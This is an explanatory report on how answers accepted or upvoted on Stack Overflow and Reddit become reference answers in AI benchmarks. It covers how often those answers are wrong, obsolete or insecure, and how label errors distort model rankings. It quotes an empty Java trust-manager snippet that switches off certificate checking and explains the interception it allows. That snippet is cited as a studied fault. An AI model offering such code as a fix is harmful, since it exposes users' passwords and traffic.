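# Answers from Stack Overflow, Reddit and similar sites as ground truth for AI evaluation: how often they are wrong, and what repairs them

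## How an accepted or upvoted answer becomes the correct answer in a benchmark

Benchmarks test AI language models on a fixed set of questions or tasks. Many pair each question with a reference answer, also called the gold answer or ground truth, which the evaluation treats as correct and compares with the model's answer. Good reference answers are expensive because someone who knows the subject has to write or check each one. Question-and-answer websites hold millions of answers that are free to copy. Readers vote on the replies to each question, and on some sites the asker marks one reply as the solution. Benchmark builders take the marked reply, or the one with the most votes, as the reference answer. Some of these replies are wrong, insecure or out of date, and the finished dataset does not identify them.

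The best-known sources are Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions that opened in 2008; its sister sites on the Stack Exchange network; and "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a forum on Reddit. Stack Overflow held 15 million questions and 23 million answers by September 2017, according to *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It has since nearly stopped growing, so a benchmark built from it today draws mostly on old posts. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives 207,169 new questions for March 2014, the site's busiest month, 109,120 for November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 for September 2026.

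### How the sites work

A Stack Overflow user posts a question with a title, a description, usually some code, and one to five tags for the language or tool. Any other user can answer, and a question may get several answers. Users comment under each post to ask for missing details, report that a solution failed, or warn that it no longer works. They can also edit their own and other people's posts.

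Readers vote posts up or down, and a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Votes on a user's posts also count toward the user's reputation, a points total that Stack Exchange describes to newcomers as "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Users need no reputation to ask, answer or suggest edits. They need a little to vote and more for privileges such as editing other people's posts without review, according to a list on Meta Stack Exchange, the site where users discuss the network.

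Only the person who asked a question can accept an answer, and only one answer per question can be accepted at a time. The FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange gives the other rules. The asker has to wait 15 minutes after posting the question, and can switch to another answer or withdraw the acceptance at any later time. The author of the accepted answer gains 15 points of reputation and the asker gains 2. Askers can accept their own answer once the question is 48 hours old, but they earn no reputation for it.

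For years Stack Overflow showed the accepted answer first, whatever its score. Staff ended this in September 2021, with a notice on Meta Stack Exchange, and Stack Overflow now orders answers by score. Its sister sites chose whether to do the same. Physics and Ask Ubuntu did, while Code Review and Puzzling kept the accepted answer first.

ELI5 users can vote on replies but cannot mark one as accepted, so dataset builders have only the vote score to judge replies by. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) summarises the forum's rules, which call for questions that seek an objective explanation of well-established facts and replies that a reader can follow without special knowledge.

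### From the data dump to the benchmark item

Stack Exchange periodically publishes a data dump, a public copy of all posts on its sites. The one that Zhang and colleagues downloaded in 2017 also contained votes, tags, comments, users and the edit history, so it included a good deal of evidence about which answers were no longer correct.

Suppose somebody wants to flip ordinary English words and asks how to reverse a string in JavaScript. A reply says to split the text into characters, reverse the list and join it again. The asker tries this on "hello", sees "olleh", and accepts and upvotes the answer. A year later a comment points out that the code garbles emoji. JavaScript stores most emoji as two units, and the code reverses their order.

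Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) built *StackEval* from the data dumps of Stack Overflow and several sister sites, including Server Fault and Ask Ubuntu. They kept a question if it had at least one upvote and an accepted answer that also had at least one upvote. They removed pairs with images or links and pairs longer than 16,000 characters. They then identified each question's programming language from its tags and sampled each language according to its popularity in Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each question by type and difficulty, and a manual review for clarity, relevance and technical accuracy followed. The result was 925 questions from January 2018 to September 2023, each with its accepted answer as the reference answer.

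The JavaScript question passes every automatic step because it is short, has no links, and concerns a popular language. Only a manual reviewer could exclude it, and only if they think of emoji, because the comment is not part of the question-answer pair.

Shah and colleagues write that their filter ensures "community validation of both the question's relevance and the answer's correctness". This overstates what the filter ensures, because two people can satisfy it if the asker accepts and upvotes the answer, as the FAQ encourages askers to do, and the answerer upvotes the question. *Who watches the watchers?*, an article on Stack Overflow's blog, describes the same filter as a way to keep only material that users had judged valuable, and calls upvotes and tags "human labeling, essentially". They are labels of a kind, but the people who added them did not know they would be used to create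 an answer key.

Other builders set slightly higher or lower requirements. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019), in *ELI5*, turned the Reddit forum into a dataset of 272,000 questions. They required a score of at least two for the question and for at least one reply, and took the highest-scoring reply as the reference. They say this ensures that one person besides the author has read the thread and thought it appropriate. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, required an accepted answer but set no minimum score. They searched the April 2025 data dump for the names of open-source Java projects, found 233,175 candidate questions, and sampled 1,318 of them across 134 projects. An experienced Java developer then read every sampled question to check whether it concerned the project, and marked 249 that did not. Alebachew and colleagues acknowledge that no one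 checked the answers this way. They call the accepted answer a "practical proxy for correctness", a convention they trace to earlier studies.

### Text to compare with, seed for tests, human baseline

The most direct way to use a community answer is to compare a model's answer with it. Fan and colleagues did this with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases two texts share. Newer benchmarks mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer. In StackEval, the judge sees the question, the accepted answer and the model's answer, and gives a grade from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as acceptable. Alebachew and colleagues had their judges rate answers from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness, again with the accepted answer in view. *RepoProbe* (2026) took accepted answers from GitHub Discussions, the forum attached to software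 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and first had a model break each one into a weighted checklist worth ten points. It also checked that the accepted answer directly answered the question. This check matters because a mistake in the answer would otherwise become a checklist item.

Forum answers can also serve as references in training. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses Reddit replies as the reference responses for 10,444 ELI5 training questions and 1,056 test questions.

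An accepted answer can also be used to write test cases. The benchmark then runs the evaluated model's code and checks the output (execution-based evaluation), so the wording of the original answer no longer matters. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 data-science tasks built this way, starting from 17,257 Stack Overflow posts with at least one vote, at least 50 views and an accepted answer. A language model discarded posts that were off-topic or had no reproducible solution, leaving 4,360. For each of these, a model wrote a problem description from the question, then wrote the tests with the accepted answer as context. After another round of quality filtering, two annotators with more than five years' experience each wrote their own solution.

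Only 17.5% of those solutions faithfully reproduced what the accepted answer proposed. Another 32.2% refined it, and 50.3% took a fundamentally different approach. Gong and colleagues wanted the fastest code, and an accepted answer can be correct but slow, so these figures are not an error rate. But they do show how far a carefully written reference may depart from the accepted answer. The annotators had to work through 1,247 candidates to get 1,000 usable tasks.

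When a community answer serves as a human baseline, judges compare it with the model's answer and say which they prefer. In 2019, when the ELI5 dataset appeared, raters preferred the Reddit reply to the best model's answer in about 86% of cases. *WebGPT* (2021) tested a model that looks things up on the web before answering, and reported that judges preferred the model's answers to the highest-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time, and to answers by people using the same browser tool 56% of the time. This suggests that a top-voted Reddit reply is easier to beat than an answer from a person who has been asked to do research. *WebGPT* also lists reasons for caution. Reddit replies seldom cite sources and have a recognisable style, so judges could often tell which answer was which. People also go to ELI5 for a fresh, simplified explanation, a quality the judges were not asked to reward.

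### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance shows only that an answer helped one person at one time. Stack Overflow's *OK, Now Define "Answered"* (2008) introduced the mark as a "simple social convention" that completes the exchange between the asker and the answerer. The FAQ tells askers to accept whichever answer was "most helpful to you, personally", and suggests that an asker with no suitable answer consider accepting the best one available. So some accepted answers are ones the asker already knew were inadequate.

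The accepted mark is still informative. In a Meta Stack Exchange post on why the company would not yet change how it displayed accepted answers, a staff member described the mark as a built-in way of saying thanks and a sign that the answer had presumably solved a problem for at least one person. The staff member also wrote that readers agree with the asker in the vast majority of cases, and gave counts from when Stack Overflow had about 5.4 million questions. Of 3,232,624 questions with an accepted answer, 344,600, or about 11%, had another answer with a higher score. In 12,933 the gap was ten points or more.

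Those counts are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem. A question with only one answer cannot show a disagreement, even if that answer is bad. As the staff member concedes, votes do not expire, so an answer that was right in 2010 keeps the score it earned then, even if it is now wrong.

When Stack Overflow changed the display order of answers in 2021, users argued about whether the asker or the crowd was the better judge. Some said the asker is the least qualified person to choose, having come to the site because they did not know the answer. Others replied that the asker has the problem in front of them and a reason to try the code, while voters often upvote whatever looks convincing. Both points seem right, which is a problem for a benchmark that needs somebody to have both expertise and a test result. On sites where there is nothing to run, the asker has no test result either.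 A moderator of Skeptics, the sister site for checking dubious claims, commented that accepting an answer "doesn't really make sense for us".

Askers can also accept a different answer at any time, but they rarely do so when the accepted one becomes obsolete. Zhang and colleagues studied 52,177 answers that had drawn comments with words such as "deprecated" or "outdated", and found no case in which the asker afterwards switched to a different answer. By their manual check, about three quarters of those comments did point to an obsolete answer.

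### Kinds of label error

A label error is a reference answer that is wrong, insecure, out of date or incomplete for the question as worded in the benchmark. The examples below are invented, except the Rails one, which comes from a comment that Zhang and colleagues quote.

| Kind of label error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong from the day of posting | The answer says that Python's `sorted()` rearranges the original list. In fact it leaves that list alone and returns a new one. |
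| Obsolete | The answer explains a feature of the web framework Ruby on Rails, but a comment warns that it is obsolete from version 3.0.0 on. |
| Insecure | The answer pastes a visitor's typed text straight into a database command. The search works, and a hostile visitor can type commands of their own. |
| Incomplete | The question is why a program crashes and how to recover the lost file. The answer deals only with the crash. |
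| Right for the asker, wrong for the question as stated | The answer reverses the asker's English words correctly and garbles emoji, which the question never ruled out. |

Zhang and colleagues call an obsolete answer "legacy" if it still works for some people, such as those who run an old version of Rails, and "invalid" if it no longer works at all. If a benchmark question names no version, a legacy answer becomes a label error, even though it would be a good reference for a question about Rails 2.

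Some reference answers are incomplete. Fan and colleagues read 500 ELI5 questions with their reference replies and judged that 94.5% of the replies fully addressed the question.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the answerer may have made no mistake. The error arises when the benchmark builder separates the question and answer from the rest of the thread. A user commenting on the acceptance FAQ pointed out that accepting whatever helped most, as the FAQ advises, could mean passing over a better answer to the question actually asked. Often the asker reveals the decisive detail in a comment, such as that the server runs an old version of Java, and the answer that follows is correct for that server. StackEval's judge receives the question and the accepted answer, without the comments. A model that gives sound advice for a current version of Java is then judged against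 an answer for an older version that the question never mentioned.

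## What wrong reference answers do to a benchmark score, in theory

One outdated Java answer changes the result on one question. Whether a hundred of them change which model comes out ahead depends on how many questions the benchmark has and on what each model answers where the reference is wrong.

### From label errors to a distorted benchmark score

Take a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Let *e* be the share of items with a label error, and call these the bad items. Three more numbers describe a model:

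- *a* is its accuracy on the other items, whose references are sound.
- *b* is its true accuracy on the bad items, meaning how often its answer there is in fact correct.
- *p* is the chance that its answer to a bad item matches the wrong reference and so earns the mark.

The sound items contribute (1 − *e*)*a* to the result. On the bad items the model earns a mark only by repeating the error, which adds *ep*:

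measured benchmark score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *ep*

If somebody corrected every reference, the bad items would contribute *eb* instead:

true benchmark score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the distortion:

distortion = *e*(*p* − *b*)

Wrong reference answers raise a model's score if, on the items that have them, the model gives the wrong reference answer more often than a correct one. They lower the score if it gives a correct answer more often. The change is at most *e*, the share of items with wrong reference answers, and doesn't depend on the model's accuracy on items with correct reference answers.

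Suppose that 10% of the references are wrong and that two models take the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items (*a*) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| True accuracy on bad items (*b*) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Chance of matching the wrong reference (*p*) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Measured benchmark score | 0.720 + 0.040 = 0.760 | 0.738 + 0.005 = 0.743 |
| True benchmark score | 0.720 + 0.050 = 0.770 | 0.738 + 0.080 = 0.818 |
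| Distortion | −0.010 | −0.075 |

Model B is better on both kinds of item and has a true lead of 4.8 points, but model A scores 1.7 points higher on the benchmark.

A ranks above B once A's advantage on the bad items, *e* × (0.40 − 0.05), outweighs B's advantage on the sound ones, (1 − *e*) × 0.02, which happens when more than about 5.4% of the references are wrong. The ranking also depends heavily on *p*. If A had matched the wrong reference on only 15% of the bad items, its measured score would have been 0.735 and B would have kept a narrow lead.

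### The ceiling, and why better models lose more

A model that answers every question correctly has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0, so its measured score is 1 − *e*. If 10% of the references are wrong, it scores 90%. A model can score higher than that only by matching some of the wrong references.

Researchers ran into this problem in spam filtering long before language models. Cormack and Kołcz report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that labels from user feedback contained more errors than the best filters made, even when those filters were trained on labels from the same source. User feedback on spam is fairly similar to the accepted mark on Stack Overflow, since in both cases the label comes from someone dealing with their own problem.

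Faulty reference answers can cap a benchmark's scores, as they do in SWE-bench Verified, where models change real software and tests serve as the reference answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject working solutions. That is at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task correctly but could not guess what the faulty tests required would score at most about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

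Weak models lose fewer points to label errors than strong ones because they would have failed many of the bad items anyway. With 10% bad references and *p* at zero, a model that truly solves 30% of the bad items loses 3 points, and one that solves 95% loses 9.5. Bad items also make up a larger share of a model's apparent mistakes as *a* rises, from 18% at 0.50 to 36% at 0.80 and 69% at 0.95.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured the share of models' apparent mistakes that came from faulty questions in subsets of older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, read every question that at least one model had missed, and corrected the reference answer or dropped the question where it was faulty. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, the average model missed 18.8 of 300 questions before the clean-up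 and 4.3 afterwards, so faulty questions had caused 77% of the apparent mistakes. The share was 48% on GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, and zero on two sets of computer-generated logic puzzles. In image recognition, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models and found that 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate were on images flagged as mislabelled.

When the leading models have similar scores, a few wrong reference answers can decide their order. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this for the task of choosing which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The best models now score near 95% on the paper's corrected test, and the top three model families are statistically indistinguishable. Benchmarks can reach this stage quickly. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, the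 suggested successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Making a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that a model fails also concentrates the label errors. Model B in the example fails 25.7% of all items by the benchmark's count, and items with wrong references make up 9.5 points of that. A new benchmark built from these failures would have wrong references for 37% of its items, up from 10%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found errors multiplying in a similar way in image benchmarks derived from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and estimated their error rates at 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's.

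### Why a model may match a wrong reference

With free-text answers, *p* may not be close to zero for several reasons, even though a model will rarely match a particular wrong answer by luck.

A model can make the same mistakes as the reference answers, most obviously because the Stack Overflow data dump is public. Models trained on it learn from the accepted answers, including the bad ones, and may reproduce them when a benchmark includes the same question. A later section covers the evidence for memorised answers. They can also repeat a common mistake on a question they have never seen. If many Stack Overflow answers on database access paste user input straight into the command, a model trained on them can do the same on a new question, and the reference answer, which comes from the same site, may well have the same weakness.

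Models also share mistakes. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher agreement, especially among more accurate models. The study did not compare the shared mistakes with wrong references, but if the accepted answer repeats a popular misconception, many models could plausibly give it too.

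A question's wording can lead a model to a faulty reference answer. Vendrow and colleagues judged 30 of the 300 SVAMP questions to be faulty, yet their figures imply that the average model still matched the reference on roughly half of them. Most of the 30 were badly written rather than paired with a plainly wrong answer, and a model can interpret an unclear question the same way its writer did.

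*p* can also differ a great deal between models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On a sound item, abler models are more likely to give the reference answer. Land and Bikel ranked items by how strongly the results suggested that abler models were less likely to give it. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong reference, according to a language model that weighed the judgements of several strong models.

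Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the wrong references. On benchmarks that test preferences between responses, most reward models (models that rate responses, often to train other models) showed no tendency to do so. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the wrong reference 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It was trained on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Land and Bikel say the results could also come from tuning the model too closely to these benchmarks, and that their data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Either way, this model's benchmark score is too high compared with the others'.

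### The 2021 study of ten test sets

The theory of testing against imperfect labels predates current benchmarks. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) worked out how many test samples from a labeller with a known error rate are worth one perfectly labelled sample, assuming that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. The empirical argument that label errors can mislead people about which model is best comes mainly from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

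"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. For each set, an algorithm flagged the items where a trained classifier's prediction clashed most strongly with the given label. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items they checked as errors. The average error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

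In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. They checked only images the algorithm had flagged, so Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review a sample that included unflagged images. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 for the crowd workers, and found problems with 16% of the unflagged images, which raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. But more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were pictures that fitted two labels equally well, and only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better label.

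When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking of 34 ImageNet models stayed largely the same. On the mislabelled images alone, it changed greatly. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on those images against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. In the terms used above, the large models had a higher *p* and a lower *b*.

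The models had not seen the test images in training, so memorising them cannot explain this. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning systematic mistakes in the training labels, such as when annotators regularly mistake one animal for another. They also suggest that researchers chose the designs of newer models based on their results on the flawed test set. Both explanations could apply to models trained on Stack Overflow.

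To find how many label errors would change the overall ranking, the study raised the share of mislabelled images by removing correctly labelled ones at random. On ImageNet, that share began at 2.9%, counting only errors with a clear correction. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a similar reversal took an increase of 5 percentage points. The simulation assumes that additional errors would resemble those already found, and it covers only image classifiers from before 2021. The results of Land and Bikel suggest that a tendency to match wrong labels is not a general feature of stronger models today.

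### When the ranking survives

Label errors don't change the ranking or the gaps between models if *p* − *b* is the same for every model, because every benchmark score then shifts by the same amount. If *p* is zero for every model, the models rank by their accuracy on the sound items. Models A and B would then score 0.720 and 0.738, so B, the better model, would win, but by 1.8 points instead of 4.8.

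When a question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, every incorrect answer matches a wrong reference, so *p* = 1 − *b*. If the reference errors are random, items with wrong references are no harder than the rest, so *b* = *a*. The measured score is then *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, which rises with *a*, so models keep their true order on average. At 10% errors, the gaps between models shrink to 80% of their true size, and detecting them takes roughly 1.6 times as many items.

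Dorner and Hardt (2024) derived this shrinkage in *Don't Label Twice*. They concluded from it that someone with a fixed labeling budget who wants to know which of two classifiers is better should label more items once each, rather than pay several people to label the same item and take the majority. A single label is less reliable than a majority vote, but the larger number of items more than makes up for it.

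That looks like an argument for community answers, which are plentiful and cheap. But the result depends on the worse model fitting the label errors no more closely than the better one does. Dorner and Hardt note that this can fail if, for example, a model was trained on part of the test set. The expected gap between the two models' scores can then have the wrong sign, in which case the chance of picking the better model falls towards zero as items are added. If one of two models has learned a site's mistakes and the other has not, adding more questions from that site could make the wrong ranking look more certain. Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for anyone who needs a model's actual accuracy rather than its rank.

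In published checks on real benchmarks, correcting flawed questions has sometimes changed model rankings and sometimes not. *BenchMarker* (2026) ran ten language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and then removed the flawed questions. Removing questions whose wording broke the rules of good test-writing moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number at random. Removing questions that appeared to have leaked online, or that a model could answer by a shortcut, did not change the ranking. Stanford HAI's article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a larger change, with DeepSeek-R1 moving from third lowest to second place after a benchmark was revised. A later section covers relabelled benchmarks in detail.

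### How little a small audit settles

All of these calculations need a value for *e*, and benchmark builders usually estimate it by checking a sample. Suppose an expert reads 100 randomly chosen items and finds 10 wrong references. The Wilson score interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the plausible range. With an observed rate *r*, a sample of *n* items and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

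[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For *r* = 0.10 and *n* = 100, this works out at about 5.5% to 17.4%. A benchmark the size of StackEval, with 925 items, could therefore have between about 50 and 160 bad references. Models A and B from the example are practically tied in the measured ranking at the lower limit, while A leads by 4.4 points at the upper limit. An audit of 1,000 items that found 100 errors would narrow the range to between 8.3% and 12.0%. Finding no errors in 100 items is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

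The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the person checking is always right. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished talking, is unusual in reporting its checker's mistakes. One listener checked 197 clips, from which the study estimated that 97.1% of the test labels were correct, but three of the listener's verdicts turned out to be wrong. The study warns that any model scoring much above 97.1% would be agreeing with the labeller's errors. The best model scored only 86.13%, so the uncertainty in the 97.1% estimate hardly matters here.

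Audits that do not sample at random have a different weakness. Vendrow and colleagues read only the questions that at least one model had missed, so they could not find a wrong reference that every model matched, which is why they call their error counts a lower bound. This is a particular problem for a benchmark built from Stack Overflow, because all the models may have learned the same errors from the site.

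## Expert readings of accepted Stack Overflow answers

The most direct way to find out how many accepted answers are wrong is to have experts read them. Researchers have done this mostly for code that deals with encryption, passwords and secure connections. Published security rules define what counts as a mistake, so an expert can often judge an answer without knowing the asker's project. Askers are also unlikely to catch these mistakes, because insecure code usually runs.

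### 8,690 pieces of Java code

Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, started from a data dump of more than 40 million Stack Overflow posts. They kept answers to questions with any of 93 tags, such as "ssl", "aes" and "android", then used Baker, a tool that identifies which software library a piece of code calls, to select code that used a Java security library. This left 25,855 snippets from 23,224 answers. Because that was too many to read, they ran a program that detects duplicated code and kept only snippets with a near-copy elsewhere in the set. This gave them 8,690 snippets in 2,657 groups.

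They read each of these snippets and checked it against a fixed list of faults from an earlier study of Android apps. The table gives the main faults on the list and the share of relevant answers that had at least one.

| Area | Main faults | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure connections (SSL/TLS) | Accepts any certificate or any server name, or uses a protocol version older than TLS 1.1 | 70% |
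| Random numbers | Uses Java's ordinary generator, or starts the secure one from a fixed value | 48% |
| Symmetric encryption (one key both locks and unlocks) | Uses a weak cipher such as DES, or writes the key into the code | 46% |
| Hashing (turning data into a short fingerprint) | Uses MD5 or SHA-1 for passwords or signatures | 29% |
| Asymmetric encryption (separate keys to lock and unlock) | Uses keys that are too short, such as RSA keys under 2,048 bits | 6% |

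A snippet with any listed fault counted as insecure. A snippet that used a security library and had none of the faults counted as secure. The other 5,569 snippets were unrelated to security. An answer counted as insecure if any of its snippets did. This made 644 answers (45%) insecure and 785 secure.

Askers had accepted 536 of these answers, of which 239 (45%) were insecure. They had accepted secure and insecure answers at nearly the same rate (38% and 37%), so acceptance gave almost no information about security.

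Votes were no better as a guide. Insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for secure ones, and their threads had about twice as many views. Chen and colleagues also compared the two groups by rank, so that a few very popular answers could not dominate, and found no difference in score (*p* = 0.97). The higher average probably comes from a small number of famous insecure answers, not from a general preference for insecure code. A benchmark built from the site's most popular questions could include several of those answers.

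Answers from users with high reputations were slightly less likely to be insecure. Users with at least 20,000 points, whom the site calls trusted users, wrote 208 of the answers, and 71 of these (34%) were insecure.

### An accepted answer that switches off a security check

The largest group of insecure near-copies had 32 snippets, all for cases where Java rejects an app's secure connection to a server because something is wrong with the server's certificate.

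A certificate ties a domain name to a server's public key, and a recognised authority signs it. Before the app sends any data, Java checks the signature and checks that the name in the certificate matches the address. These checks often fail during development, because many developers make their own certificates for test servers. Java then stops with an error, and the developer searches for the message on Stack Overflow.

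The code in this group gets rid of the error by replacing the part of the program that does the checking. In Java this part is called a trust manager, and it rejects a certificate by raising an error. The answers supply a trust manager with nothing in it:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) {
    // empty, so every certificate passes
}
```

Chen and colleagues' example snippet also sets Java to accept any server name. The app now connects and still encrypts what it sends, but it no longer checks who is receiving it. Somebody who controls a café's wireless network can reply in the server's place with a home-made certificate, read the user's password, and pass the traffic on to the real server so that nothing looks wrong.

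The asker cannot discover the weakness by trying the code, because nobody is attacking the test server. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 answers. One answer included a warning not to use the code in a real product, six had a comment about the weakness, and the other 25 had no warning. A safer answer makes the app trust the developer's own certificate and keep checking all others, which takes more code.

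If one of the 13 accepted answers were used as a reference answer, a model that pasted in the empty method would match it, but one that explained how to trust a single certificate would not. The accepted answer may still have suited an asker who only wanted to test something on one machine.

### What the 45% describes

Of the answers containing duplicated Java security code, 45% were insecure. This is not an error rate for Stack Overflow as a whole or for all its answers about security.

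The use of duplicates may have pushed the figure up. Groups of insecure snippets had 3.8 members on average, compared with 3.0 for secure ones. If people copy insecure code more often, a sample made entirely of copied code will contain more of it than a random sample would. The duplicated answers also had more views than the ones Chen and colleagues left out, so the sample leans towards answers that more people see.

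Other choices could have lowered the figure. For example, snippets counted as secure if their weaknesses were not on the list. Chen and colleagues discussed doubtful cases and rechecked a random sample of labels, but they do not report how often two readers independently gave the same label.

Some of the insecure answers were reasonable when they were posted. Four of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used TLS 1.0, and researchers did not demonstrate a practical attack on it until 2011. These answers are still label errors in a benchmark that asks the same questions today.

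### Other topics and other rules

Two more studies read code by hand and arrived at very different rates, largely because they chose their samples and their rules differently.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2024), in *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, read 400 posts about symmetric encryption in Java. Two readers independently checked each question and its accepted answer against 13 rules, and a third settled disagreements. They found at least one violation in 327 posts, or 82%.

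This figure includes faults in the asker's own code, and 149 of the posts had no accepted answer, so it is not the share of bad accepted answers. Of the 251 posts with an accepted answer, 209 contained a violation somewhere. Only 17 accepted answers fixed a fault or warned about it. Firouzi and Ghafari then searched all 3,426 posts on the topic with text patterns and checked many of the matches by hand. Most faults were in the questions, but accepted answers introduced new ones in 234 posts, about 14% of those with an accepted answer.

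So the usual problem with these answers is that they leave a fault in the asker's code uncorrected. For example, an asker might post code with a hard-coded encryption key and ask why decryption fails, and the answer might fix the decryption without mentioning the key. Whether that is a label error depends on what the benchmark expects of a good answer.

A model can also match an insecure reference answer without ever having seen it, because both start from the asker's faulty code. Firouzi and Ghafari gave 100 of the questions to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and it repeated almost every fault in the asker's code in its own answer. Only three of its answers had no violations, compared with 42 when they asked for a secure solution.

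The 82% also depends on a contested rule that counts every use of CBC encryption as a risk. CBC is a "mode", a way of applying a cipher that works on short blocks of data to a longer message. It hides the patterns that ECB mode reveals by encrypting identical blocks identically, but it does not detect tampering. Firouzi and Ghafari consider CBC acceptable in some settings and bad practice between a client and a server. They could not tell from a snippet where the code would run, so they counted every use, and CBC appeared in 164 of the 400 posts. Chen and colleagues counted CBC as a fault only in secure connections, so they would have passed many of the same snippets.

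*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,325 C++ answers that programmers had linked to in their own code on GitHub. The answers had an average score above 82 and contained 2,056 distinct snippets. Three readers with training in secure programming discarded the clearly harmless snippets, then reread the remaining 498 together with the question, the comments and the official documentation. They found 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers, about 5% of the answers.

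One of these was the accepted answer to a question about generating a random string, which had a score of 263 and more than 174,000 views. The code picks each character from a list of 62 letters and digits. C++ stores a null character at the end of such a list, and the code treats it as a 63rd choice. Since a null character marks the end of a string, roughly 15% of ten-character strings would come out too short. An asker who tried the code once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. The code also never gives the random number generator a starting value, so the program produces the same strings each time it runs.

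The 5% rate is probably so much lower than 45% because most C++ answers have little to do with security, whereas every snippet that Chen and colleagues labelled used a security library. The 5% also isn't quite the share of bad answers on the site, because Verdi and colleagues read every version of each answer, including versions that later edits had replaced.

Verdi and colleagues' readers often disagreed. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Twelve graduate students then went through the cases and decided by majority vote. Firouzi and Ghafari report agreement of 0.86 on a similar scale. Their figure is probably higher because most of their 13 rules concern whether a particular setting appears in the code, while Verdi and colleagues' readers had to decide whether a missing check could cause harm. In *Copying code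 from Stack Overflow?*, a 2019 article on the Stack Overflow blog, Verdi's colleague Ashkan Sami called the reading "exhaustive work" and said that the vulnerabilities that remained were real.

Verdi and colleagues also sent 174 reports to projects that had reused the code. Fifteen developers replied, and none disputed the finding. Eight left the code as it was, arguing that outsiders could never reach it. So few replies only weakly confirm the labels, but they do show that programmers can agree that code has a weakness and still find it good enough for their purpose.

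### Not the best answer, or wrong

Two other studies examined whether the accepted answer was the best one available. Disagreement about which answer is best is common and doesn't necessarily mean the accepted answer contains an error.

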